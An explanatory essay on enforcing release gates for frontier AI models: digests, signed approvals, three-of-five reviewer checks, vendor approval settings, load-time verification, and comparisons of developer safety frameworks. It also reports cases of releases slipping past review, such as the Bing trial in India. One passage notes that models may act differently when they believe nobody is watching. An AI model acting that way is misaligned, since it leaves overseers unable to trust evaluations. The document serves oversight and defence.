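# Enforcing AI Release Gates and Sign-Off Without Trusting the Developer

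## What is a release gate, and who must be trusted for it to work?

A release gate is a check that stops an AI model from moving to a wider stage of use until stated conditions are met. These conditions usually include test results and a sign-off, which is a recorded approval by a named and authorized person or body. Software companies have long used such checks for ordinary programs. For developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), a gate is also one way to keep the commitments in their safety frameworks. In these published documents, developers list the dangerous capabilities they test for and commit to stronger safeguards or a halt when a model passes a certain level of ability.

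In most cases the company that wants to release the model also writes the conditions, runs the tests, employs the approvers and owns or rents the computers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. A gate can still be useful under these conditions, but how useful depends on whom the relying party (the regulator, customer, rival or member of the public who acts on the result) is prepared to distrust.

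### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint body for approving models, the Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's 2023 account of its safety policies, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, and agreed capability thresholds triggered a review before a model's first release or downstream deployment. Microsoft wrote that the companies had applied this review to several frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. By that account, the board should have reviewed any model as capable as GPT-4 before it reached users.

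Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed the tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had begun testing a new version of Bing there in 2022, that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did so without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald carried the story with that denial. A later text of the same article, reposted by the blogger JL (2024), includes Microsoft's reversal. Shaw said that after "more research" the company had found that Bing "did run a small flight" (a trial on a share of users) with results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The board approved the tests afterwards.

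So the company with the most reason to deny the central fact has confirmed it. Other parts of the story have fewer sources. Kokotajlo says the board learned of the test through reports of Bing acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's board of directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article drawing on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

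Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, said that the model did not present a huge risk. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she was concerned about the precedent, because as the technology grows more powerful, a company needs safety processes "we know are being followed reliably".

Bing's operation does not seem to have depended on the board's approval. Microsoft could already run the model in its own search engine, and the review happened only if people remembered, or chose, to request it. Two years after the event, a Microsoft spokesman gave a false denial about which model had run in India, and outsiders had no record to check it against.

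### The stages of release

A model passes through up to five stages, and promotion means moving a particular version from one stage to the next. During training, computers adjust the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds. The finished weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer can stop a training run and delete the result, and nothing more needs to be done if nobody has copied the files or let the model act on other systems.

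Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff may have it write code or run experiments. The company can withdraw access in minutes, but it may have trouble tracing all the code the model wrote in the meantime, and it cannot recall anything the model sent to outside machines. A release gate applied only at public launch comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. Brundage and colleagues stress that such harm can arise even when a company never offers a model to external users, so they want auditors to examine internal deployment.

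Limited access means that the developer opens the model to chosen customers or testers, or to a fraction of ordinary users. The Bing flight in India is an example, although the users reportedly did not know they were taking part. A safety board and a product team can easily disagree about whether such a trial counts as a deployment, so a usable gate needs a definition of deployment agreed in advance.

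When a model is offered as a public service, anyone can send it requests, but the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. The developer can switch the service off. It can also replace the model overnight without changing the product name, which makes repairs easier but makes it harder to establish which model is running. Users keep whatever they have already obtained from the model.

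Publishing the weights is the only promotion that nobody can reverse. The developer can delete its own copy, but every downloaded copy still works, and its holder can alter it. Theft of the weights has a similar effect, except that the thief is the only new holder. A mistaken promotion at an earlier stage can be at least partly repaired if somebody notices it. If Kokotajlo is right, the first sign in the Indian case was a chatbot behaving oddly.

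### Naming one model exactly

A product name is too imprecise for a release gate. "GPT-4" referred to a series of model files that changed from month to month, and Microsoft's two statements depended partly on whether an early version counted as GPT-4. Identifying an exact version requires some simple cryptography.

Suppose a company called Marlow trains a model called Heron. On 2 March its testers receive the seventh version, Heron-7, whose weights fill a terabyte of storage. Marlow computes a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common standard, a digest is 256 bits long whatever the file's size and is usually written as 64 characters. Heron-7's begins with 9f3a, and anyone with the file can compute the same value. On 18 March engineers retrain the model slightly to make its answers shorter. The new version, Heron-7b, has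 a completely different digest, beginning with 41c8, even though the two versions might seem identical in conversation.

Finding a second file that matches a given digest by brute force would take about 2^256 attempts. A developer who prepared both files could look for any matching pair, which would take about 2^128. Neither is feasible, so in practice a digest identifies one file. It also reveals nothing useful about the weights, so Marlow can publish it without publishing the model. A digest does not show that the model is safe. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, its standing instructions, the filters that screen requests and the tools it can use, so Marlow's release record for Heron-7 lists a digest for each.

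A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Marlow's safety reviewer, Ines, signs a short message containing the digest 9f3a, the approved stage (limited access) and the date, 20 March. If someone later alters any of these, the signature no longer matches. The signature proves that somebody used Ines's key, but not that she read the test results or was free to refuse.

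An attestation is a signed statement about a file, a process or a machine that another party can check. Marlow's testers might attest that they ran a set of biology tests on the file with digest 9f3a on 10 March, and give the scores. Some processors can produce a similar statement about the code loaded into them. The signature shows who or what made the statement, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true.

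### The four claims

When Marlow announces that Heron-7 has passed its release gate, the announcement amounts to four claims:

1. The right people approved the release.
2. The evidence they relied on was sound.
3. The approved model is the one running.
4. No unapproved model is running.

They can fail independently, and a technique that supports one of them may do nothing for the rest.

Signatures are most useful for showing that the right people approved. In winter 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Requiring a signed approval for each enhancement, stored where the directors could check it, would have shown the discrepancy at once.

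Reviewers can follow every rule and sign in good faith but still be wrong, because the evidence they rely on may be unsound. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release, but got four. SecureBio cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. More time would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure test results mean much outside the settings of the test. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to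 evaluate how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. Test results still have some value, and Mallen also sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

Checking that the approved model is the one running means comparing digests. If a server should hold a model with digest 9f3a but holds 41c8, then Marlow is serving Heron-7b, which nobody tested. The comparison must be repeated because developers keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Each comparison also requires access to the server, which outsiders normally lack.

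The claim that no unapproved model is running differs in kind from the other three because it requires a complete list of the model digests running at a given stage. Showing that the approved model is running only requires checking that a particular server's digest is among those the reviewers approved for that stage. But any computer missing from the list could be running an unapproved model. Microsoft's 2023 statement that GPT-4 went through review may be accurate for the launch early that year, which Shaw said a predecessor of the safety board had approved, but it has no bearing on an earlier trial that nobody had put before the board.

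### The four levels of distrust

Whether a gate is good enough depends on the party it is meant to restrain. One way to test it is to list everything the gate relies on (reviewers, keys, test records, servers, the people who can change its settings) and cross out whatever the distrusted party controls. If the remaining items can still block the promotion, or at least reveal it, the gate works against that party. Each remaining item is a trust assumption, such as one reviewer's honesty or the soundness of one chip.

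A team can be careless even when everyone means to follow the rules. Suppose an engineer at Marlow selects the wrong folder when promoting Heron-7b. A deployment tool that compares digests finds 41c8 instead of the 9f3a that Ines signed for, and stops the promotion. Approval settings in ordinary software tools can do this with little effort. It hardly matters who can change the check, since nobody at Marlow is trying to get round it.

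It matters a great deal when a manager is in a hurry. Suppose a rival is about to launch, and the manager gives the testers four days when they asked for twenty. The digest still matches and Ines's signature is still valid, so the tool lets Heron-7 through on thin evidence, without the manager having to falsify anything. OpenAI's history suggests that this kind of pressure is common. The Sun Journal reported that testers compressed the safety evaluations of its GPT-4o model into a single week in 2024 despite complaints from employees, although the staff expected the model to pass. A year later, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days. Marlow can guard against its manager by setting a minimum test period and choosing reviewers and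 tool administrators who do not report to him.

All of those protections depend on the company's leadership, which can shorten the test period, reassign Ines and instruct the administrators. It also largely decides what the directors and the public hear. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the testimony and notes that Musk, who brought the case, runs a competing AI company. This is one witness's account, but if a chief technology officer had to take a colleague's word on whether lawyers had waived a review, an outsider is in a much worse position to know.

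A company can try to constrain its leaders by giving a board committee the power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes a safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board that "supposedly" has this power. Such a committee needs accurate information, much of which must come from staff whom the leadership can dismiss. Koch (2026), writing from the perspective of people who help AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings expose the dangers of self-policing.

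Leaders sometimes stop their own releases. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This counts in favour of voluntary gates, but OpenAI's leadership agreed with the decision, so it doesn't show whether the gate could have blocked a release they wanted.

An outsider who doesn't trust Marlow's leaders needs evidence from people those leaders cannot dismiss or mislead in order to rely on Heron-7's gate. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ in how much an auditor depends on what the company provides. They place the best current practice at AAL-1. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically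 and organisationally feasible.

Finally, suppose that Marlow's own government wants Heron-7b used for military work and wants other countries to believe that only Heron-7 exists. An independent auditor was the answer to dishonest leaders, but even an honest auditor in Marlow's country may not be free to report what she found. She is subject to that government's laws, as are the judges who would protect her and the firms that run the data centres. The relying party is now a foreign government, which needs evidence that does not pass through anyone Marlow's state can command, for example from its own inspectors or from hardware that both sides have examined. Even this evidence covers only the sites and machines that the foreign government knows about, so it could confirm that Heron-7 runs in every data centre Marlow has declared and still be unable to tell whether Heron-7b runs in an undeclared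 one.

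## How can a workflow block a model until named reviewers approve it?

Ordinary software is enough to stop a careless engineer or a hurried manager from releasing an unapproved model. A company keeps a model registry, a database of model versions with their test results and approvals, and sets its servers to load only versions with the required approvals. A company can easily build the registry but fail to set up the servers to check for approvals. MLflow's *AI Model Registry Management Checklist for MLOps Engineers*, from the project behind a common open-source registry, warns that a registry that only records approvals leaves an audit trail but doesn't stop anyone from promoting a model without authorization.

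### From registration to loading

Yusuf, an engineer at Marlow, starts by registering Heron-7. The registry computes the weights file's digest, 9f3a, and opens an entry under it. If someone later saves a different file under the name Heron-7, the registry gives it a separate entry with no approvals.

Testers then attach each result as an attestation that names 9f3a, so scores from an earlier version of Heron cannot count toward this one. MLflow's checklist does not allow a model to be promoted without this attachment.

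Each reviewer reads the results and signs a message containing a decision. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposal for releases made up of several linked files, requires each approval to state the type of decision, the approver's role, the exact version, its digest and the time. It also forbids using an approval of one file as approval of another unless a policy explicitly permits it. If Marlow left out the type of decision, a signature that meant "I have checked the biology scores" could be mistaken for permission to release.

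A small program called the policy check collects the signed messages for 9f3a, discards the invalid ones and counts the rest. The serving system, which loads the weights onto processors and answers users' requests, runs this check before it loads any file. It computes the digest from the file itself and ignores the file's name.

Marlow's rule fits in a few lines:

```
may_load(file, stage, today):
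    d = sha256(file)
    if any test result required for stage is missing for d:
        return NO
    found = empty set
    for each message m stored under d:
        if m.reviewer is on the reviewer list
           and m.signature matches m.reviewer's public key
           and m.digest == d and m.stage == stage
           and m.decision == "approve" and today <= m.expiry
           and m.reviewer did not register d:
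               add m.reviewer to found
    return YES if found has 3 or more members, else NO
```

Because `found` is a set, a reviewer who signs twice counts once. An approval stops counting after the expiry date. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a similar check for AI agents that deploy software. In its example, the agent must collect signed statements from the testing, code-review and security-scanning systems. Each statement has an expiry time and applies to a single deployment request. The policy also requires at least two approvals.

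### Three of five

Marlow has five reviewers: Ines, Lena, Priya, Tomas and Yusuf. Any three can approve a promotion to limited access.

Ines approves on 20 March. Yusuf approves the next day, but the check ignores his signature because he registered the model. Priya signs on 23 March but mistakenly names internal deployment as the stage. Her signature is valid only for that stage, so the total is still one. She signs a corrected message on 24 March, which brings the total to two. Tomas declines because he wants longer tests of the model's hacking ability. Lena approves on 25 March, the total reaches three, and the server loads Heron-7.

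If one byte of the terabyte file changes, through a disk fault or a deliberate edit, the server computes a new digest, which begins with c07e, and finds no approvals for it. Nobody has to notice the change or revoke the old signatures, because they are valid only for the original file. A one-byte change would probably not affect the model's answers, but the check can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, so it treats the altered file as a new model.

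Under a rule that requires k approvals from n reviewers, k willing reviewers can release a model and n − k + 1 unwilling ones can block it. If the rule requires three approvals from five reviewers, both numbers are three. Excluding Yusuf leaves four eligible reviewers, so Tomas needed only one colleague to join him in blocking the release. Raising k makes it harder for a manager to find enough compliant reviewers, although at k = n one person on holiday can delay a release. The arithmetic assumes that reviewers decide independently. If three of them report to the same manager, that manager may in effect control all three votes. The check does not cover what reviewers should look for before they sign, which depends on the company's safety framework.

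### Approval settings in GitHub, SageMaker and DataRobot

GitHub is a platform where companies store code and run the automated jobs that deploy it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, administrators can name up to six users or teams as required reviewers for a deployment environment, such as "production". Any job that targets that environment then waits for approval, but one reviewer's approval is enough, so this setting cannot enforce Marlow's three-of-five rule. Marlow would have to write its own service to count signatures and connect it as a custom protection rule, a feature that GitHub still labels a preview.

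On GitHub, a required reviewer can start a deployment and then approve it, unless an administrator turns on a setting that forbids this (GitHub's *Actions*, 2023). Administrators can also force a waiting job through without approval by default. GitHub (2023) labels this power "break glass", and a company can turn it off for each environment. It is useful when a website goes down at night, but a company that uses the environment as a release gate has little reason to keep it.

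On GitHub, a job cannot read the environment's secrets, such as passwords and keys, until a reviewer approves the job. If those secrets include the only credentials for Marlow's production servers, an unapproved job cannot reach the servers. But reviewers approve a job and not a model file, so the job's instructions must name the digest 9f3a to tie the approval to that file.

Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for building and running models, marks each model version in its registry as pending, approved or rejected. According to *CreateModelPackage*, a technical reference from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a version must be approved before anyone can deploy it. The status does not apply to "unversioned" models, which sit outside the registry's groups. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that a person can change the status with one menu choice, or a program can change it automatically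 when a test score is good enough. In AWS's project templates, approval starts the deployment. If someone withdraws approval by changing a version's status to rejected, the template deploys the latest version that is still approved.

A single status field can't set a minimum number of approvers or stop people from approving their own work, so the customer's administrator has to write permissions that impose these restrictions. AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle* gives the example of barring data scientists from moving a model from development to production. AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* offers sample permissions for three roles, in which a data scientist hands the model to a quality specialist and only the lead engineer can approve it for production. The text of these samples describes a stage called "QA", but the code, which is what the server enforces, checks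 for one called "Staging".

DataRobot, a commercial platform for managing models, has the strictest self-approval rule of the three. Its *Model deployment approval workflow* prevents anyone, including administrators, from creating and approving a deployment from the same account. However, a new deployment marked "NEEDS APPROVAL" can already make predictions, and DataRobot only recommends contacting an administrator before using it. Changes to an existing deployment, such as replacing its model, do wait for a reviewer.

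Administrators can set, edit, pause or delete approval policies, according to DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies*. A policy may cover only deployments above a certain importance. The person who creates a deployment chooses its importance rating, and so has some influence over whether anyone reviews it. Administrators can also choose what happens when nobody responds to a request. For example, they can have the system cancel a model replacement after seven days. A release gate should always treat a lack of response as a rejection.

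| | GitHub environments | AWS SageMaker | DataRobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | Administrators of the environment | Administrator who writes the permissions | Administrators with permission to manage policies |
| Approvals needed | One, from up to six users or teams | One change of status | One review |
| May authors approve their own work? | Yes, unless a setting forbids it | Depends on the permissions | Not from the same account |
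| Are administrators exempt? | Yes, unless a setting forbids it | They control the permissions | Not from the self-approval ban, but they can pause or delete the policy |
| What happens before approval | The job waits | Nobody can deploy the registered version | A new deployment can already run |

These tools and their defaults are designed for companies that want to avoid mistakes. Other vendors choose similar defaults. Oracle's *Model Governance* describes a system in which users may approve their own models unless an administrator changes a setting. All these products can hold an ordinary engineer to the approval rule, but an administrator can relax it.

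### Signed provenance

An approval stored in a vendor's database is only as trustworthy as that database. Signed provenance is a record of where a file came from and what people or machines did to it, which other parties can check for themselves. Several open-source projects provide the necessary components, which work together.

The in-toto project treats production as a series of steps and requires whoever performs each step to sign a record of it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes in-toto's later statement format, which has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. For Marlow, the subject could be the file with digest 9f3a, the predicate type could be "release approval", and the predicate could contain Ines's decision, the stage and the date. A standard wrapper called DSSE holds the statement and its signatures.

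SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses the same format to record how someone built a file. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the record's fields, which include the builder's identity, the instructions, the parameters and the digests of everything that went into the build. The equivalent for a model is a record of its training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform that runs the training job and produces a signed record of it, so the engineer doesn't have to write one. A verifier can later upload a model file, and the platform compares its digest with the recorded one.

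Sigstore lets reviewers sign approvals without keeping a private key for years, during which it could be lost or stolen. The reviewer logs in with their ordinary work identity, receives a short-lived key, and signs. A transparency log, which others can inspect, stores the signature. The gate then depends on whoever runs the login system.

A large model is usually a folder of files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed a format that signs a list of the digests of all the files in the folder. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the format as a way for organizations to verify that models are authentic and comply with their policies. According to OpenSSF, the software works with any model format or size and accepts Sigstore identities, certificates or plain keys. The verifier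 has to supply the identity it expects, as the sample commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show, because a valid signature from a stranger provides no assurance. IBM's *Signature verification* describes signature verification for its Granite models as experimental and tells users to make sure, before they check the signature, that nobody has added, removed or modified a file.

Some publishers already sign their models routinely, including NVIDIA, which has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, defines three levels of maturity for signing. At Level 1, a company signs its model files. Level 2 adds signed links between a model and the things it depends on. A release gate needs Level 3, which adds automatic checks against a policy.

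A signature of this kind is evidence that the right people approved if the signed statement records an approval and the verifier knows who was entitled to give it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions against treating build records, in-toto statements or model inventories as automatic proof of human authority or system safety. *Arya Forge* (2026), a system for approving releases of training data, uses hashes to detect later changes, but its documentation states that they cannot prove an approval was correct when it was recorded.

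### A promotion gate for AI models

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) combine these pieces into a gate for language models. They are concerned that developers assemble AI systems from other people's files, including weights, datasets and software packages, and that nothing ties the claims about those files to the files themselves. Their gate controls entry to each trusted environment, whether for training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or deployment.

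The gate checks two bundles of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, main training settings, and hardware used to make the model, along with records of the run such as its start and end times and the digests of its outputs. These claims are in-toto statements signed with Sigstore. Release claims describe how others can use the model safely. They identify the file by digest, name its format, declare any embedded code, summarize malware scans and basic tests, and list the permissions the model needs, such as network access.

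After checking the evidence, the gate allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the decision. Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model from a public site. The file has no signing identity, and its format allows it to run code while loading. The gate quarantines it and lists possible fixes, such as repackaging the model in a safer format. If the company also runs a trial load in isolation and the file tries to contact outside machines, the gate blocks it.

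Quarantine would be useful in a release gate too. If Heron-7 arrives with its biology results but without its hacking results, Marlow can hold the file and tell the testers what is missing, rather than reject the model for good or let it through.

The four-page position paper by Tan and colleagues reports no results. They plan to test the gate on compromised software packages, malicious model files and models with backdoors (hidden behaviour that a rare input triggers). They would measure coverage as the share of steps in these scenarios that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. A gate that quarantined everything would do very well on that measure, so they also need to count false alarms on harmless files, as they plan to do. They accept that scanning a file cannot fully detect a subtle backdoor.

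None of the design's release claims is a person's approval, so Marlow would have to add its reviewers' signatures as a further claim. The tests in the release claims are minimal checks that the model works, not a study of dangerous capabilities. The design also assumes that the environment running the gate enforces the policy and keeps its logs. That is reasonable when the threat is a file from an outsider, but the design does not address what happens when the company itself is under suspicion.

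### Checking again when the model loads

A gate in the deployment pipeline checks a model once, but the server may load its weights much later and from somewhere else. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before any use, at every step.

Many systems have a built-in gap between the check and the loading. Companies commonly run their servers with Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across many machines and can inspect a program before it starts. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that uses this feature to reject any unsigned container image, a package holding a program and the files it needs. The model's weights are often not in the package. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) explains that a helper program usually downloads them from storage as the server starts,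 after the inspection is over. If someone has replaced the file in storage, the server starts normally and serves the replacement.

Kliukovkin proposes putting the check inside the helper program because it is the only component of the serving platform that handles every downloaded byte. The helper would compare the download's digest with the expected one, verify the signature, and refuse to continue if the digests didn't match. Models packaged as container images don't need this, since Kubernetes has access to a reference to them in advance. In Kliukovkin's measurements, computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. A 140-gigabyte model took about 41 minutes to download from storage, so computing the digest during the download would add roughly two seconds.

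This check also has gaps. It runs once, when the server starts, and does not run again if only the main program restarts. Kliukovkin assumes that the machine, the software controlling the cluster, and every program sharing the model's storage are trustworthy.

There may also be an innocent reason why the file that runs differs from the one the reviewers signed. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. The quantized file has a new digest. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied the 200 most downloaded repositories of one popular quantized format on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Of the 198 that had a weights file, none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes, partly because the format has no field for the necessary details. But when Liu and Tsai supplied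 two missing settings for four of the repositories, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

A signature on the quantized file shows who signed it, but not whether it was converted correctly from the original. The simplest option for Marlow is to test and sign the exact file it will serve. If its reviewers prefer to sign the full-precision weights, someone other than the engineer who made the quantized copy should repeat the conversion and compare the digests of the two quantized files.

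A check at loading also has to be installed everywhere the model runs. When Microsoft tried an early GPT-4 in Bing, a check on OpenAI's servers would not have stopped Microsoft from loading the model on its own. A developer that gives a partner its weights can ask the partner to install the check, but must then trust the partner to keep it.

### Changes that should void an approval

Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes its digest, which automatically voids the approval. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning may alter only some of a model's weights, and proposes remeasuring and re-signing only those parts. This would save computing time, but it shouldn't shorten the review, because the number of altered weights is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

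Changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the model's tools or its filters does not change the weights file. Neither does adding an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server applies while the model runs. If reviewers sign only 9f3a, Marlow could give Heron-7 internet access and remove its biology filter, and the approval would still be valid.

Marlow's release record lists a digest for each of these parts, so the reviewers should sign the digest of the record. The serving system then checks the signatures and compares each part's digest with the one in the record. If any part has changed by even one byte, the system no longer has an approval. *SAGE* (2026), a design for controlling high-impact AI systems, includes a signed release manifest of this kind. The manifest covers the model, its policies and tools, the monitoring, the results of risk tests, the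 approvers' roles and an expiry date. Restoring the system after a rollback requires a new manifest, so nobody can revive the old approval by switching the model back on.

Requiring three signatures for every edit would be a mistake, because a company may reword its system prompt several times a week, and reviewers who must approve every small change will soon stop reading them. MLflow's checklist has a sensible starting point, which is to create a new version for every change to code, prompts or training settings. The company can then decide how much approval each kind of change needs.

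Fine-tuning should require new tests and a full set of signatures. A new tool should require the same if it lets the model run code, spend money or contact outside systems, because the model could do none of these things when it was tested. The case is clearest for removing or weakening a safeguard or switching off monitoring, since the reviewers may have approved the model only because that protection was there. A small edit to the system prompt could need only an automatic rerun of the tests and one reviewer's signature, and adding a stricter filter might need no more than that. Someone other than the engineer who wants the change should decide which level of review it needs.

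Existing products don't cover all of this. DataRobot's list of events that can trigger a review includes replacing the model and changing its importance rating, but it has no separate entry for a new system prompt, tool or filter.

### Who controls the gate

The pseudocode assumes that someone honest maintains the rule and its threshold, that someone honest maintains the list of reviewers and their keys, and that the serving system runs the check. If any of these assumptions is false, valid signatures no longer show that the gate worked.

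Separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no single person can complete it alone, narrows the assumption. Excluding Yusuf from the count is one example, but dividing the administrators' powers matters more than excluding authors. Marlow can give the reviewer list to one team and the serving system to another, and require three signatures from the current reviewers for any change to the rule itself. MLflow's checklist lets the governance team read every log and change nothing, and it reserves certain promotions for an automated account that no human can log in to. An improper release would then need people from several teams to cooperate, which a hurried manager would find much harder to arrange quietly.

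A tamper-evident log helps expose what separation of duties fails to prevent. In a simple version, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its digest, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and repairing the mismatch means rewriting every later entry. Anyone who kept a recent digest can detect the rewrite. If only Marlow kept one, it could rewrite the whole log undetected, so someone else, such as an auditor, has to hold a copy. Even then, the log covers only the events that Marlow's systems write to it, so it would contain no trace of a server that never ran the check.

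Marlow's leadership can still order staff to serve the model without the check. Nothing in the workflow would then prevent the model from running, unless an outsider holds part of a key that the server needs to decrypt the weights. The chief executive could also stay within the rules by replacing three of the five reviewers, since their successors' signatures would be equally valid. The log would record the replacement, but the company decides who can read the log.

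## Which release conditions in safety frameworks can a gate check?

Marlow's policy check counts signatures and confirms that test results exist, but it doesn't set the standard those results must meet. Developers describe that standard in their safety frameworks, and software can enforce only part of it. A program can confirm that somebody ran a test or that a named officer signed, and it can compare a score with a limit once people have agreed on one. But the decisive condition in all three frameworks below is that the remaining risk is low enough to accept, and a person has to judge that.

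### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the table below describes version 2, from April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document explaining how its practices fit new laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

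All three companies set capability thresholds for dangerous abilities. Their frameworks also refer to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, and marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A safety case is a written argument, open to challenge, that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body separate from management that helps choose the company's directors.

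| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for stealth |
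| Evidence required | A Risk Report every three to six months; a separate analysis when a public model is significantly more capable | A Capabilities Report before deployment; a Safeguards Report for models that reach a threshold | A capability assessment before the first external deployment; a residual risk assessment at any threshold, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft the report | The Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
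| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who may grant an exception | No separate procedure; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and the board can change it | The chief executive or a delegate can accept residual risk; OpenAI can lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | The governance function can skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers |
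| Does it cover internal deployment? | Risk reporting covers some internal models, in some cases up to 30 days after Anthropic identifies the risk | Partly: High cyber ability requires safeguards before large-scale internal use, and any Critical ability requires them during development | Only high-risk internal use, and only under the AI research and stealth thresholds |

The decision-maker is always inside the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it (OpenAI wrote that the group cannot "filibuster"). Anthropic gives its board and the Trust a veto, but only over decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk. Google DeepMind does not identify a single officer or committee as the decision-maker. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, is positive about the new tracked levels but describes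 the governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgment.

Other developers' frameworks vary more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The comparison used an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which was stricter about halting.

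### Conditions software can check now

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. Marlow's check already enforces this kind of rule.

Several of Anthropic's commitments are about dates and headcounts. The company must share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. When a report goes to outside reviewers, they must receive it within a week of the board receiving it. A program could confirm both from an access log. Tying a report to a release would be harder, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. The gate would need to confirm that the latest report is less than six months old and that this report, or a separate analysis, covers the model being released.

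The approval rule is also easy to write for Anthropic, because the company names two officers whose signatures a program could check for. Google may well have an internal list of who makes up its "appropriate governance function", but an outsider would need to see that list to write the equivalent rule.

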